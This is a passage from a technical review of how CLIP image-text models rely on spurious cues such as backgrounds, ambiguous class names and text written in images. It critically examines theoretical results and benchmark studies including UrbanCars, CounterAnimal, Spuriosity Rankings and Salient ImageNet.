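CLIP would classify cows on grass almost perfectly but do worse than chance on cows on sand. These figures are only illustrative, because the theorem is asymptotic, applying as the number of pairs grows without limit and the correlation approaches 1. It doesn't establish how many pairs are enough for the leading terms to be accurate.

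The proof also appears to contain two mistakes. It uses $2\mu p-1$ for the covariance between animal and background, while the data model gives $\mu(2p-1)$, and it sets the average strength of a test image's background to 1 instead of $\mu$. Recalculating the example from the data model gives an error of 77% and an accuracy of 99.5%, so the conclusion still holds, and the cue is more harmful than the stated bound implies.

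With $\mu = 1$, the slip makes no difference and the formulas become those of Xue and colleagues. The same simplified CLIP is therefore fairly robust to a cue as strong as the animal and badly misled by one twice as strong. Theorem 1 shows that CLIP's loss can fail, but it doesn't cover supervised classifiers, so it doesn't show whether CLIP's loss is better than a supervised one. Real backgrounds may usually be weaker than the theorem requires, since OpenAI's ViT-L/14 still recognised 70% of the animals on CounterAnimal's hard backgrounds.

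### What the captions need to describe

The captions in both models mention the background, so its inclusion does not explain why the two results differ. Removing it from the captions would change nothing in the cow-and-camel model. The score for "a photo of a cow" depends on how the image features vary with the caption's description of the animal, and grass is correlated with cows whether or not the caption mentions grass.

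Detail about the animal in the captions does matter. If captions contain only "cow" or "camel", the weight on the animal falls from $1+\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$ to 1, while the weight on the background stays the same. The table shows the resulting error on images whose background contradicts the class, calculated directly from the data model with the other values as in the example. A model that ignored the background would get 16% of these images wrong.

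| Cue strength μ | Captions describe the individual animal | Captions only name the animal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 46% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 77% | 97% |

Detailed captions lower the error at every strength, but they can't make up for a cue twice as strong as the animal.

The linearised loss may exaggerate the reliance on spurious cues, because it gives weight to any image feature that correlates with the caption, even one that adds no information. Without noise, the animal in the image matches the animal in the caption exactly, so an ordinary regression that predicted the caption's animal from the image's animal and background would give the background zero weight. CLIP's real loss may not behave like either the linearised loss or the regression.

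Two other theories reach opposite conclusions about captions that leave out the background. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, argue that such captions cause the bias. If most photographs captioned "a photo of a landbird" show land, the model may learn to associate the phrase with land and then label a waterbird on land as a landbird. Their supporting theorem describes the consequences of this association but assumes that the model has already formed it, so it doesn't establish that incomplete captions cause the bias.

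*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves almost the reverse for another simplified loss. When this loss is minimised, the encoders keep only the features that captions report reliably. If captions give an animal's shape but omit its size and sometimes get its colour wrong, the image vector depends on shape alone, even when size and colour correlate with it. Leaving the background out of captions would then make a model more robust.

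Ye and colleagues consider a background that almost always accompanies the class, so a model has very few examples from which to learn to separate the two. Cai and colleagues instead assume unlimited data, a background that never fully determines the animal, and a model that reaches the best possible solution. They also note that their simplified loss may not have the same solution as CLIP's real loss. Web data lie between these cases, with some polar bears on grass but not many, so we can't tell from either theory what CLIP will learn from them.

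### Tests with digits and real captions

Xue and colleagues tested their first mechanism with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. The task was to separate low digits (0–4) from high digits (5–9). In training, 99.5% of the low digits had a blue background and 99.5% of the high digits had a red one, with three shades of each colour. The test images had random background colours. Each caption was a list of 200 numbers, one of which encoded the digit and another the colour. The researchers varied how often captions gave the exact digit instead of only "low" or "high", and how often they gave the exact shade instead of only "blue" or "red".

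A small network trained with a version of CLIP's loss was more robust than a supervised one when the captions gave the exact digit. Its advantage shrank as captions gave the exact digit less often, while the shade of the background made little difference. Both results match the theory, even though the network isn't linear. But the captions were far cleaner than web text, and the researchers designed them to contain the detail that the theory requires.

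Their evidence from real captions is weaker. They trained small networks on top of OpenAI's frozen encoders, using two captioned datasets, MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions. For a given accuracy on ordinary images, the networks trained with CLIP's loss did better on shifted ImageNet test sets than those trained on labels, and replacing the captions with labels reduced the benefit. However, the CLIP networks were less accurate on ordinary images, so the two kinds were about equally accurate on the shifted sets. The frozen encoders had also already learned from OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs. Finally, the test sets mix changes of style, viewpoint and background, so they don't isolate spurious cues.

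In a separate experiment, the researchers trained CLIP on MSCOCO and removed comparisons between images and captions of the same class. This reduced robustness, as the theory predicts, but the same change had no clear effect in the small networks.

The theory of Xue and colleagues would predict little benefit from Flickr titles such as "A Phone Call at Night", which rarely describe how an object looks. This makes their results easier to reconcile with the finding by Fang and colleagues that the training images explain almost all of CLIP's robustness, although Xue and colleagues present their results as a challenge to it.

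### Objects on coloured backgrounds

Wang and colleagues tested their theory with ColoredCOCO, a dataset of nine classes of object from the COCO photo collection on plain coloured backgrounds. In the training images, each class appeared on its own background colour 80% of the time and on one of ten other colours otherwise. In the shifted test images, the objects appeared on the colours of other classes.

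They fine-tuned two of OpenAI's CLIP models in three ways. The first used CLIP's loss with captions that named only the object ("a photo of airplane"). The second used the same loss with captions that also named the background colour ("a photo of airplane in cyan background"). The third was ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a new classifier on top of the image encoder. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

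| Model and training | Usual colours | Shifted colours |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no fine-tuning | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP loss, object named | 95.7% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP loss, object and colour named | 94.1% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 94.4% | 5.3% |
| ViT-B/16, no fine-tuning | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP loss, object named | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP loss, object and colour named | 97.1% | 1.7% |
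| ViT-B/16, supervised | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Five of the six fine-tuned models scored well below chance on the shifted images, so they must have been relying on the colour. The contrastive loss did not reliably prevent this. It helped in one case, with a ViT-B/16 whose captions named only the object, but for the ResNet-50 the supervised version did slightly better.

Both encoders did worse when the captions named the colour. This counts against the idea that a model will ignore a background once captions describe it separately. But the experiment doesn't test the conditions Xue and colleagues set out, because none of the captions described how one airplane differs from another or mentioned other objects in the picture. When the captions named only the object, there were just nine different ones, so the task was close to ordinary classification.

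CLIP's text encoder might have failed to capture the captions' meaning. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues ran another experiment with coloured digits, replacing the text encoder with exact codes for the digit and the colour. The table gives accuracy for two classes on test images with the usual colours reversed.

| Digit matches label in training | Colour matches label in training | "Contrastive" | Supervised |
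|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 81.9% | 80.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| 75% | 75% | 43.2% | 43.8% |
| 75% | 90% | 16.4% | 17.1% |

The two methods perform almost identically throughout, and both fail when the colour predicts the label better than the digit does. But with exact codes, the contrastive task becomes two classification tasks, one for the digit and one for the colour, and the researchers implemented it that way. The result is therefore better evidence about adding a second label than about contrasting images with varied captions.

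ColoredCOCO is also weak evidence about what CLIP learns in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the two models lost less than two points on the shifted colours, so they had not learned this cue from the web. They learned it during fine-tuning, from a small dataset in which it was very reliable. The researchers also chose the training settings by accuracy on images with the usual colours, which favours models that use the cue. Pretraining uses hundreds of millions of different captions, so a fair test would require training CLIP from scratch on such data while varying how much of each image the captions describe.

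## Model size, data size and data quality in 194 models

Theory doesn't settle whether larger models or larger datasets make CLIP less reliant on spurious cues. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tests this on 194 public models. On images with two misleading cues, accuracy had almost no relationship with model size but rose with the amount of training data. Earlier results on CounterAnimal showed the opposite, with larger models doing better and more data hardly helping. Much of the disagreement comes from how the new test works and which models the paper compares.

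### The models and the two tests

All 194 models come from OpenCLIP, a public library of CLIP code and trained models. They have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, and their 24 training datasets range from 13 million to 12.8 billion images. The largest of the 16 model families is the standard CLIP vision transformer, with 85 models. Newer families include SigLIP 2, with 15 models, and MobileCLIP2, a set of six fast models from Apple.

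Sarridis and colleagues tested each model zero-shot on ImageNet and on two datasets with spurious cues. One of the two is CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, where the task is to tell blonde hair from other colours. Gender is the spurious cue because few of the blonde people are men. The two hair categories and two genders give four groups.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the other dataset, UrbanCars, to test two cues at once. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with a smaller object pasted beside it.

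| Part of the image | Urban | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Car (the answer) | Sedans, hatchbacks, sports cars | Pickup trucks, vans, SUVs |
| Background (a cue) | Alleys, crosswalks, petrol stations | Forest, field and desert roads |
| Object (a cue) | Fire hydrants, stop signs, traffic lights | Cows, horses, sheep |

The combinations form eight groups. In the training set, each cue matches the car 95% of the time, so both cues conflict with the car in only 0.25% of images. The test set has the same number of images in every group. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that a supervised ResNet-50 trained on the unbalanced images scores 98.5% on average but 20.0% in its worst group. The 194 zero-shot models never train on these images, so any link they make between trucks and cows comes from web data.

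### What goes with higher accuracy

The researchers summarised the trends with Spearman's rank correlation. They ranked the models by a property such as size, ranked them again by accuracy, and compared the two orders. Without ties, the correlation for $n$ models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated.

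| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Larger models are usually better on ImageNet and somewhat better on CelebA, but model size doesn't correlate with performance on UrbanCars. The correlation between data size and performance weakens much less from ImageNet to UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy also predicts UrbanCars performance poorly. For example, a SigLIP model and a MetaCLIP 2 model have almost the same ImageNet accuracy (83.1% and 83.0%), but they score 86.4% and 31.2% in their worst UrbanCars groups.

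The number of parameters is a crude measure of size because it combines the image and text encoders. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026) trained 30 combinations of encoders on the same 12 million captioned images. For most image encoders, zero-shot accuracy fell once the text encoder passed a certain size. One combination matched the standard ViT-B/16 model with 55% fewer parameters. A weak correlation with total size could therefore hide a benefit from larger image encoders, although the correlation on ImageNet was strong despite this problem.

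### Larger encoders on the same data

The 194 models differ in more than size, so correlations across all of them can't isolate the effect of size. Sarridis and colleagues therefore identified 11 groups of models that differ in encoder size but share a family, training dataset, image resolution and patch size. The table shows the six groups with at least three encoder sizes.

| Family and training data | Image width in pixels | Encoders | UrbanCars, worst group |
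|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 224 | L, H, g, bigG | 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0%, 78.4% |
| CLIP, CommonCrawl-2.5B | 224 | L, H, bigG | 48.0%, 26.8%, 55.6% |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 224 | L, H, bigG | 52.8%, 79.2%, 58.4% |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 336 | L, H, bigG | 58.4%, 78.4%, 58.4% |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI-10B | 256 | B, L, g | 82.4%, 34.4%, 50.4% |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI-10B | 384 | B, L, g | 78.4%, 38.4%, 73.6% |

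Comparing every pair of sizes within each group gives 26 comparisons. The larger encoder is better on ImageNet in 25 of them, with an average gain of 2.63 points over all 26. On CelebA it is worse in 16, with an average loss of 0.56 points. On UrbanCars it loses 4.22 points on average, but it is better in 12 comparisons, worse in 13 and tied in one.

The average loss of 4.22 points means little because individual changes range from −48 to +35. The comparisons also overlap, so the low score of the ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B affects three of them. Nine of the 26 comparisons involve SigLIP or SigLIP 2 and average −14.9 points, while the other 17 average +1.5. Larger encoders don't reliably do better on UrbanCars, but the evidence that they do worse comes mostly from these two related families.

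Swings this large can't be due to chance in the choice of test images. The scores are nearly all multiples of 0.8 points, which suggests 125 test images per group. The standard error of a score near 50% would then be about 4.5 points.

### What a score below 50% means

The MetaCLIP 2 model was right on only 31.2% of one group, while guessing between the two possible answers would be right half the time. Something must have biased it towards the wrong answer, but not necessarily the background or the object.

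Consider two invented models. Model A relies on the cues, while model B ignores them but calls most cars urban.

| Car | Background and object | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | Both urban | 95% | 95% |
| Urban | Both country | 31% | 95% |
| Country | Both country | 95% | 31% |
| Country | Both urban | 31% | 31% |

Models A and B both have a worst-group accuracy of 31%. When accuracy is averaged over the two types of car, model A falls from 95% to 31% if the cues conflict with the car, while model B stays at 63%. Li and colleagues had raised a different objection to using worst-group accuracy for UrbanCars, that it covers only groups where both cues conflict. They proposed reporting the loss of accuracy for each cue separately and for both together. Sarridis and colleagues report only worst-group accuracy for individual models, so their scores can't distinguish a model like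 A from one like B.

The prompts make it quite likely that a model favours one class overall. The researchers described urban cars as "compact", "sports" or "sedan" and country cars as "truck", "jeep" or "pickup", each in the template "a photo of a … car". The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) lists the 68 car models that count as country cars, and 43 of them are vans or SUVs not made by Jeep. None of the three country words describes a minivan well. The list also includes an Aston Martin convertible, for which "sports" would be the natural choice. A model could get such images wrong even if the cows had no effect on its prediction.

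Sarridis and colleagues repeated the tests with the 80 templates they had used for ImageNet. The correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and the correlation with data size rose from 0.41 to 0.49. They conclude that the overall trends are the same, and model size is still the weaker predictor. But 0.19 is no longer negligible, because in the original results they treat a correlation of the same size, between image resolution and UrbanCars accuracy, as statistically significant. As far as the description shows, the new templates kept the same few words for the cars, so they would not have fixed the problem with vans.

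Prompts also affect worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where Ye and colleagues found that choosing prompts with their method gave consistently higher accuracy than choosing them at random or averaging them.

### One conflicting cue and two

The researchers also calculated correlations separately for images where neither cue, one cue or both cues conflicted with the car.

| Conflict with the car | Correlation with model size | Correlation with data size |
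|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background only | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Object only | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Sarridis and colleagues argue that larger models use context better, which helps when the context agrees with the car but not when several cues contradict it. They call the problem one of complexity because model size matters less as the number of cues rises.

The number of cues can't be the whole explanation. Size predicts accuracy almost as well with a conflicting background (0.49) as with no conflict (0.52), but much less well with a conflicting object (0.25), although both conflicts involve a single cue. Perhaps larger encoders are better at detecting a small cow or stop sign, and so are more easily misled by it. The cues also differ in kind, because a cow is a separate object that a caption might well mention, while a forest road is only scenery.

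All four correlations with size are also higher than the 0.05 correlation for the worst of the eight groups. The worst group can differ between models, and a model's bias towards one type of car has its full effect on that group. This is another reason why the 0.05 doesn't prove that size has no effect on how well models resist spurious cues.

### Does more data help?

The correlation of 0.41 with data size includes models trained on very small datasets. Models trained on CommonPool-13M, a dataset of 13 million images, average 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 21.2% in their worst UrbanCars group. These models can barely recognise anything, so the better results of models trained on larger datasets are weak evidence about spurious cues.

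The researchers list average scores for 19 datasets. Across these averages, the rank correlation between dataset size and UrbanCars accuracy is about 0.63. Without the three smallest datasets, which have fewer than 130 million images each, it drops to about 0.38. With only 16 datasets left, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

A cleaner test compares models that share an encoder and a data source. The published figures allow this for LAION and for MetaCLIP, whose developers select and balance web images by the concepts named in their captions.

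| Training data | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 66.4% | 52.0% |
| LAION-2B | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 71.2% | 54.4% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B (MetaCLIP) | 70.8% | 69.2% |

With five or six times as much data, the ViT-B/32 gained 14 or 15 points, but the ViT-B/16 stayed within a point of its earlier score. More data seems to help an encoder that uses coarse patches catch up with one that uses finer patches. It doesn't seem to help an encoder that already uses finer patches, though four pairs of scores are too few to be sure.

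Going from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches fairly consistently lowered UrbanCars accuracy, by an average of 6.8 points across seven matched pairs. The only pair that improved was trained on DataComp-1B. It was also the only pair that improved on ImageNet, so its two models probably differ in more than patch size. Without that pair, the average loss is 9.5 points.

Other evidence suggests that a larger dataset doesn't remove a cue that is common on the web. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) found that going from 10 billion to 100 billion training examples did not weaken a SigLIP model's association between gender and occupation. Li and colleagues found that many web photographs of cardboard boxes carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and that adding one to ImageNet photographs makes models more likely to predict "carton". The watermark raised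 accuracy on actual cartons by 12 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M and by 16 points for a larger ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B.

### Is curation worth 25 points?

Sarridis and colleagues make a stronger claim about data quality. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, which they call curated, average 78.7% in their worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they call unfiltered. They attribute the 25-point gap to "curation alone".

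The comparison doesn't support this, because CommonCrawl-2.5B is itself curated. Hugging Face's *metaclip h14 fullcc2.5b* describes a model trained on 2.5 billion CommonCrawl images and identifies it as a MetaCLIP model. Scores also vary widely between encoders around the 54.1% average. The two ViT-B models in the table above score 70.8% and 69.2%, while the L, H and bigG models score 48.0%, 26.8% and 55.6%. DFNDR-2B leads the ViT-B models by only 8 to 10 points.

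DFNDR-2B also contains more than carefully chosen images. Faghri, Vasu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileCLIP2*, describe how they made it:

1. They started with DFN-2B, about 2 billion image-text pairs that a filtering network had selected from the web.
2. Another model wrote additional captions for the images.
3. Two existing CLIP models, the teachers, turned the images and captions into vectors, which the researchers stored with the data.
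4. During training, the new model learns to reproduce the teachers' pattern of similarities between images and texts. Its loss is $(1-\lambda)L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda L_{\text{distill}}$, where the second term measures how far its similarities differ from the teachers'.

In a small-scale trial with about 12 million images, replacing DataComp images with DFN images raised ImageNet accuracy from 44.6% to 49.9%, and adding the teachers and the new captions raised it to 63.0%. The trial did not measure reliance on spurious cues, but the UrbanCars averages are consistent with a large effect on it.

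| Training data | ImageNet | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| DFN-5B | 83.4% | 77.0% |
| DFN-2B | 79.9% | 62.8% |
| DataComp-1B | 77.3% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-1B | 54.0% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-12.8B | 74.7% | 60.8% |

DFN-2B is filtered the same way as DFNDR-2B but doesn't use teachers, and models trained on it score 16 points lower. That gap is most of the supposed benefit of curation. Teachers alone can't explain the DFNDR-2B models' lead either, because Apple trained the earlier MobileCLIP models on DataComp-1B with similar additions, and they average only 60.6%. MobileCLIP2 used both better teachers and better images.

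The figures also cannot separate the effect of DFNDR-2B from that of the models trained on it. The MobileCLIP2 models were trained on this dataset, and their average of 80.1% is close to the dataset's 78.7%. These models have their own encoder designs, which might account for some of the lead.

The DataComp project offers a fairer comparison, since it built DataComp-1B by filtering CommonPool. Models trained on the two datasets labelled 1B have the same average score on UrbanCars, 62.0%, even though the DataComp models score 23 points higher on ImageNet and 28 points higher on CelebA. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in encoder and length of training, and some of those listed under CommonPool also used filtered data. Still, it gives no sign that filtering greatly improves results on UrbanCars.

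The DFN-5B models are the best remaining evidence for curation. They were trained without teacher models and average 77.0%. But they are also large and were trained on more than twice as many images as the DFN-2B models, so filtering is only one possible reason for their score.

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly 131 CLIP models associate social groups, and pairs such as flowers and insects, with pleasant or unpleasant things. The choice of training dataset best predicted these associations, while the encoder's design hardly mattered. Models trained on datasets with more sophisticated filtering tended to have stronger bias, possibly because developers choose filters that raise accuracy on standard tests. These associations are different from errors caused by an image's background,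 but they suggest that a curated dataset isn't necessarily less biased.

### Why CounterAnimal gives a different answer

The most obvious difference between CounterAnimal and UrbanCars is the number of cues. CounterAnimal varies only the background. Larger models do better on it, and they also do better on UrbanCars when only the background conflicts.

They also require different knowledge. On CounterAnimal, a larger model can improve just by getting better at telling similar animals apart. COVAR showed this kind of gain, with larger encoders making fewer errors overall but about as many caused by the background. Telling a truck from a sedan is much easier, so a larger model can improve mainly by resisting the cues better or fitting the prompts better.

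UrbanCars images are also artificial. The car always takes up half the width of the picture, with an animal or a piece of street furniture pasted on its right. This controls the cues precisely, but real photographs don't have an object of fixed size beside every subject. CounterAnimal uses real photographs, without this control over the cues.

The two studies disagree less about data than they seem to. The smallest LAION dataset in CounterAnimal's comparison had 400 million images, and from that size up the UrbanCars results for the ViT-B/16 are also flat. The strong overall trend in the 194 models comes partly from much smaller datasets and partly from comparing different data sources. Neither study trained models to separate the effects of model size, data quantity and filtering, so both depend on the combinations developers happened to release.

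For someone choosing a model, the individual scores may be more useful than the trends. Six of the 194 models rank in the top 20 on both CelebA and UrbanCars, whereas about two would be expected if the rankings were unrelated. Four are from the SigLIP families, one is a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, and one is a ViT-bigG/14 trained on LAION-2B. The six range in size from a ViT-B/16 to the ViT-bigG/14, so both small and large encoders can do well.

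## Comparing the cues used by CLIP and supervised models

A CLIP model and a supervised classifier can lose the same amount of accuracy on hard photographs while making different mistakes. Studies suggest that both respond to many of the same visual cues. A classifier fitted to ImageNet labels seems to rely more on cues specific to ImageNet than zero-shot CLIP does, even when the classifier uses CLIP's image encoder. But because CLIP learns from captions, it can confuse classes with ambiguous names and be misled by text written in the image.

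### Ranking photographs by their spurious cues

An early large comparison came from the University of Maryland. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, sorted the photographs in each ImageNet class by how strongly they showed the cues that usually accompany it. Otters in water ranked high, for example, and otters on land ranked low. The ranking worked as follows:

1. The researchers took a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because people can interpret the features inside such a network more easily. For each of the 1,000 classes, they picked the five features that contributed most to the class's score.
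2. People looked at the images that activated each feature most, with the relevant area highlighted, and judged whether it showed the object itself or something else. They judged 630 of the 5,000 pairs of class and feature to be spurious. These covered 357 classes.
3. Each photograph $x$ of class $c$ then received the score

$$\text{spuriosity}(x,c)=\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i\in S(c)}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}},$$

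where $S(c)$ is the set of spurious features for the class, $r_i(x)$ is how strongly the image activates feature $i$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation within the class.

The team tested 89 models on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked test images in each of the 357 classes. Every model was less accurate on the low-ranked images, by 10 to 30 points. The class-by-class gaps had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models, and their variance was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models. The researchers concluded that the cues a model uses depend far more on its training data than on its training method.

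Part of that correlation may be unrelated to cues. Every model was tested on the same 20 photographs of each class, so a few blurred or mislabelled photographs would produce similar gaps in all the models. In 15.7% of the classes, models did better when the cue was absent. For car wheels, their accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the high-ranked photographs, which often show the rest of the car. The models presumably identified the car instead of the wheel.

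Zero-shot CLIP's gaps had the weakest correlation with those of other models. CLIP was also more accurate on low-ranked photographs than the trend across all the models predicted. Fitting a linear layer to ImageNet labels on top of CLIP's unchanged encoder shrank this advantage significantly. The paper's introduction calls CLIP the most biased, but this contradicts its results and appears to be a mistake.

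CLIP's weak correlation could mean that it relies less on spurious cues, or that it relies on cues the ranking doesn't cover. The features came from a network trained on ImageNet, so the test favours CLIP, just as CounterAnimal's CLIP-selected backgrounds favour supervised models. The linear-layer result is easier to interpret because the encoder stays the same. Its vectors must contain information about the cues, and a layer fitted to ImageNet labels seems to use that information more than CLIP's text vectors do.

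### Noise on the object and around it

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), of the Maryland group, reached a less favourable conclusion about CLIP in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*. They used the annotated features to mark the part of each image that shows the object, then added random noise either to that part or to everything else. If a model does not use part of an image, noise there should not change its accuracy.

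The flame is a spurious cue for the class "matchstick". Noise everywhere except on the stick obscures the flame, while noise on the stick leaves the flame visible. A model that recognises the stick itself should do well in the first case and badly in the second. The flame can also help. A ResNet-50 used it to correctly classify a photograph in which most of the matchstick was outside the frame.

To compare models, Singla and colleagues defined relative core sensitivity as

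$$\text{RCS}=\frac{\text{acc}_{\text{around}}-\text{acc}_{\text{on}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},$$

where the two accuracies are for noise around the object and noise on it, and $\bar a$ is their average. The denominator is the largest difference possible at that average. The table multiplies RCS by 100.

| Encoder | Training | No noise | Noise around object | Noise on object | Difference in points | RCS |
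|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 68.71% | 55.85% | 31.18% | 24.67 | 28.34 |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 92.22% | 84.47% | 57.59% | 26.88 | 46.39 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 76.62% | 69.32% | 58.92% | 10.40 | 14.48 |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 88.68% | 83.51% | 71.45% | 12.06 | 26.76 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 73.08% | 65.41% | 55.83% | 9.58 | 12.16 |
| ViT-B/32 | Supervised | 87.62% | 82.55% | 74.67% | 7.88 | 18.42 |

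The two CLIP transformers had the lowest RCS of the 42 models in the study. The researchers described them as highly susceptible to spurious features and suggested that using text might be another source of weakness.

However, the differences in percentage points are similar for CLIP and supervised models with the same encoder, and with the ViT-B/32, CLIP has the larger difference. The RCS values diverge mainly because the supervised models are more accurate, which leaves less room for a difference and makes the denominator smaller. They are more accurate partly because the test images came from ImageNet's training set, which they had almost certainly trained on. This explains how a ResNet-50 could reach 92% without noise. The experiment shows that noise on the object lowers the accuracy of both kinds of model much more than noise around it, but it can't show that CLIP relies more on the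 surroundings.

### Tracing an answer to components inside CLIP

Both Maryland studies found their cues in an ImageNet-trained network. *From What to How*, by a team led from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, searched CLIP itself:

1. A sparse autoencoder, the tool the Freiburg team also used, splits the vector at the end of CLIP's image encoder into components, $\mathbf{x}\approx\mathbf{b}+\sum_j a_j\mathbf{v}_j$, with at most 64 of a possible 30,000 for any image.
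2. The contribution of component $j$ is the amount by which the similarity $y$ between the image and a class name would fall without it. A quick approximation is $R_j\approx a_j\,\partial y/\partial a_j$.
3. For each class, the researchers calculated the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each component's contribution over about 200 photographs of the class.
4. They then took images of other things that scored highly for the same class name and calculated $z=(R_j-\mu_j)/\sigma_j$. They flagged a component if $z$ was above 3 and inspected it by hand.

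Suppose that a component for metal latticework adds 0.001 on average to the similarity between photographs of cranes, the birds, and the word "crane", with a standard deviation of 0.002. If it adds 0.021 for a photograph of a building site, $z$ is 10 and the component is suspicious. (These figures are invented.)

To check the method, the team deleted the components with the largest contributions. The similarity fell much faster than when they deleted active components at random, so the method identifies components that affect CLIP's answer.

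### Four types of failure

The team ran the search on a ViT-B/16 with a fifth of ImageNet's training images.

| Type of failure | Cases | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous word | 76 | The name has another meaning, as with "crane" |
| Compound noun | 78 | Part of the name fits something else, as with "Egyptian cat" |
| Text in the image | 21 | Written words or letters raise the score |
| Spurious visual cue | 57 | Something that accompanies the class raises the score |

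Names account for two-thirds of the 232 cases. The 57 spurious cues may include 50 that the team took from earlier work on ImageNet, in which case the search itself found only seven.

The tests for these failures use AUROC, the probability that a random true image of a class scores higher than a random image from outside the class. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The "spurious AUC" compares true images with the misleading ones, and the "valid AUC" compares true images with images from all the other ImageNet classes.

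For example, suppose three photographs of the bird score 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25 for "crane", and two photographs of machines score 0.29 and 0.24. The bird scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the spurious AUC is 0.67. If photographs of bananas and canoes all score below 0.20, the valid AUC against them is 1. A model can therefore separate a class almost perfectly from ordinary images but poorly from misleading ones.

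The researchers compared zero-shot classification by seven CLIP models with linear classifiers fitted to the same models' image vectors. Zero-shot CLIP did better on spurious visual cues and worse on ambiguous names and written text. The AUROC values appear only in a plot, so the sizes of these differences are hard to judge.

The choice of test images probably exaggerates both results. The ambiguous names came from CLIP's own errors, and a classifier that doesn't use names can't make the same mistake. Most of the spurious cues were known quirks of ImageNet, and the linear classifiers had been trained on ImageNet labels, with only about 50 images per class. Still, the result agrees with the linear-layer result in *Spuriosity Rankings*, although the two studies found their cues in different ways.

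The team found a similar problem with WhyLesion-CLIP, a model designed for skin images. They fitted a linear classifier to its vectors to separate melanomas from other lesions. The classifier treated a red tint as evidence against melanoma. When they made the test images redder, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. They did not report whether zero-shot classification would have avoided the error.

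### Why captions lead to these errors

ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. A supervised classifier has a separate output for each and doesn't use the class name. CLIP relies on the name, and web captions use "crane" for both, so its text encoder has to place the word near both kinds of image. If the user gives both classes the same prompt, the classes get the same text vector and so the same score for every image.

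Compound nouns cause a related problem. Many captions containing "Egyptian" describe pictures without cats, but CLIP may still score those pictures highly for "Egyptian cat".

Reading text helps CLIP match images to captions, because the caption of a photograph of a shop sign or book cover often repeats the words in the picture. A supervised classifier benefits from reading only when certain words keep appearing with one class, as the Chinese watermark does with cartons. The Fraunhofer team found components in a ViT-L/14 that respond to watermarks, captions printed in the image, car logos and the letter O.

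The effect of changing the prompt fits this explanation. The table shows how spurious AUC changed when the researchers put the class name into templates such as "an image of a …", used ImageNet's fuller class descriptions, or did both.

| Type of failure | Templates | Fuller descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous word | +0.020 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound noun | −0.001 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
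| Text in the image | +0.063 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Spurious visual cue | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

Fuller descriptions help most with ambiguous words because they give CLIP information that the short name leaves out. The team suggests that longer prompts also dilute the influence of a short word written in the image. Better wording had no measurable effect on errors caused by spurious visual cues, so users can't expect to fix them by rewriting the prompt.

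### A logo on every truck

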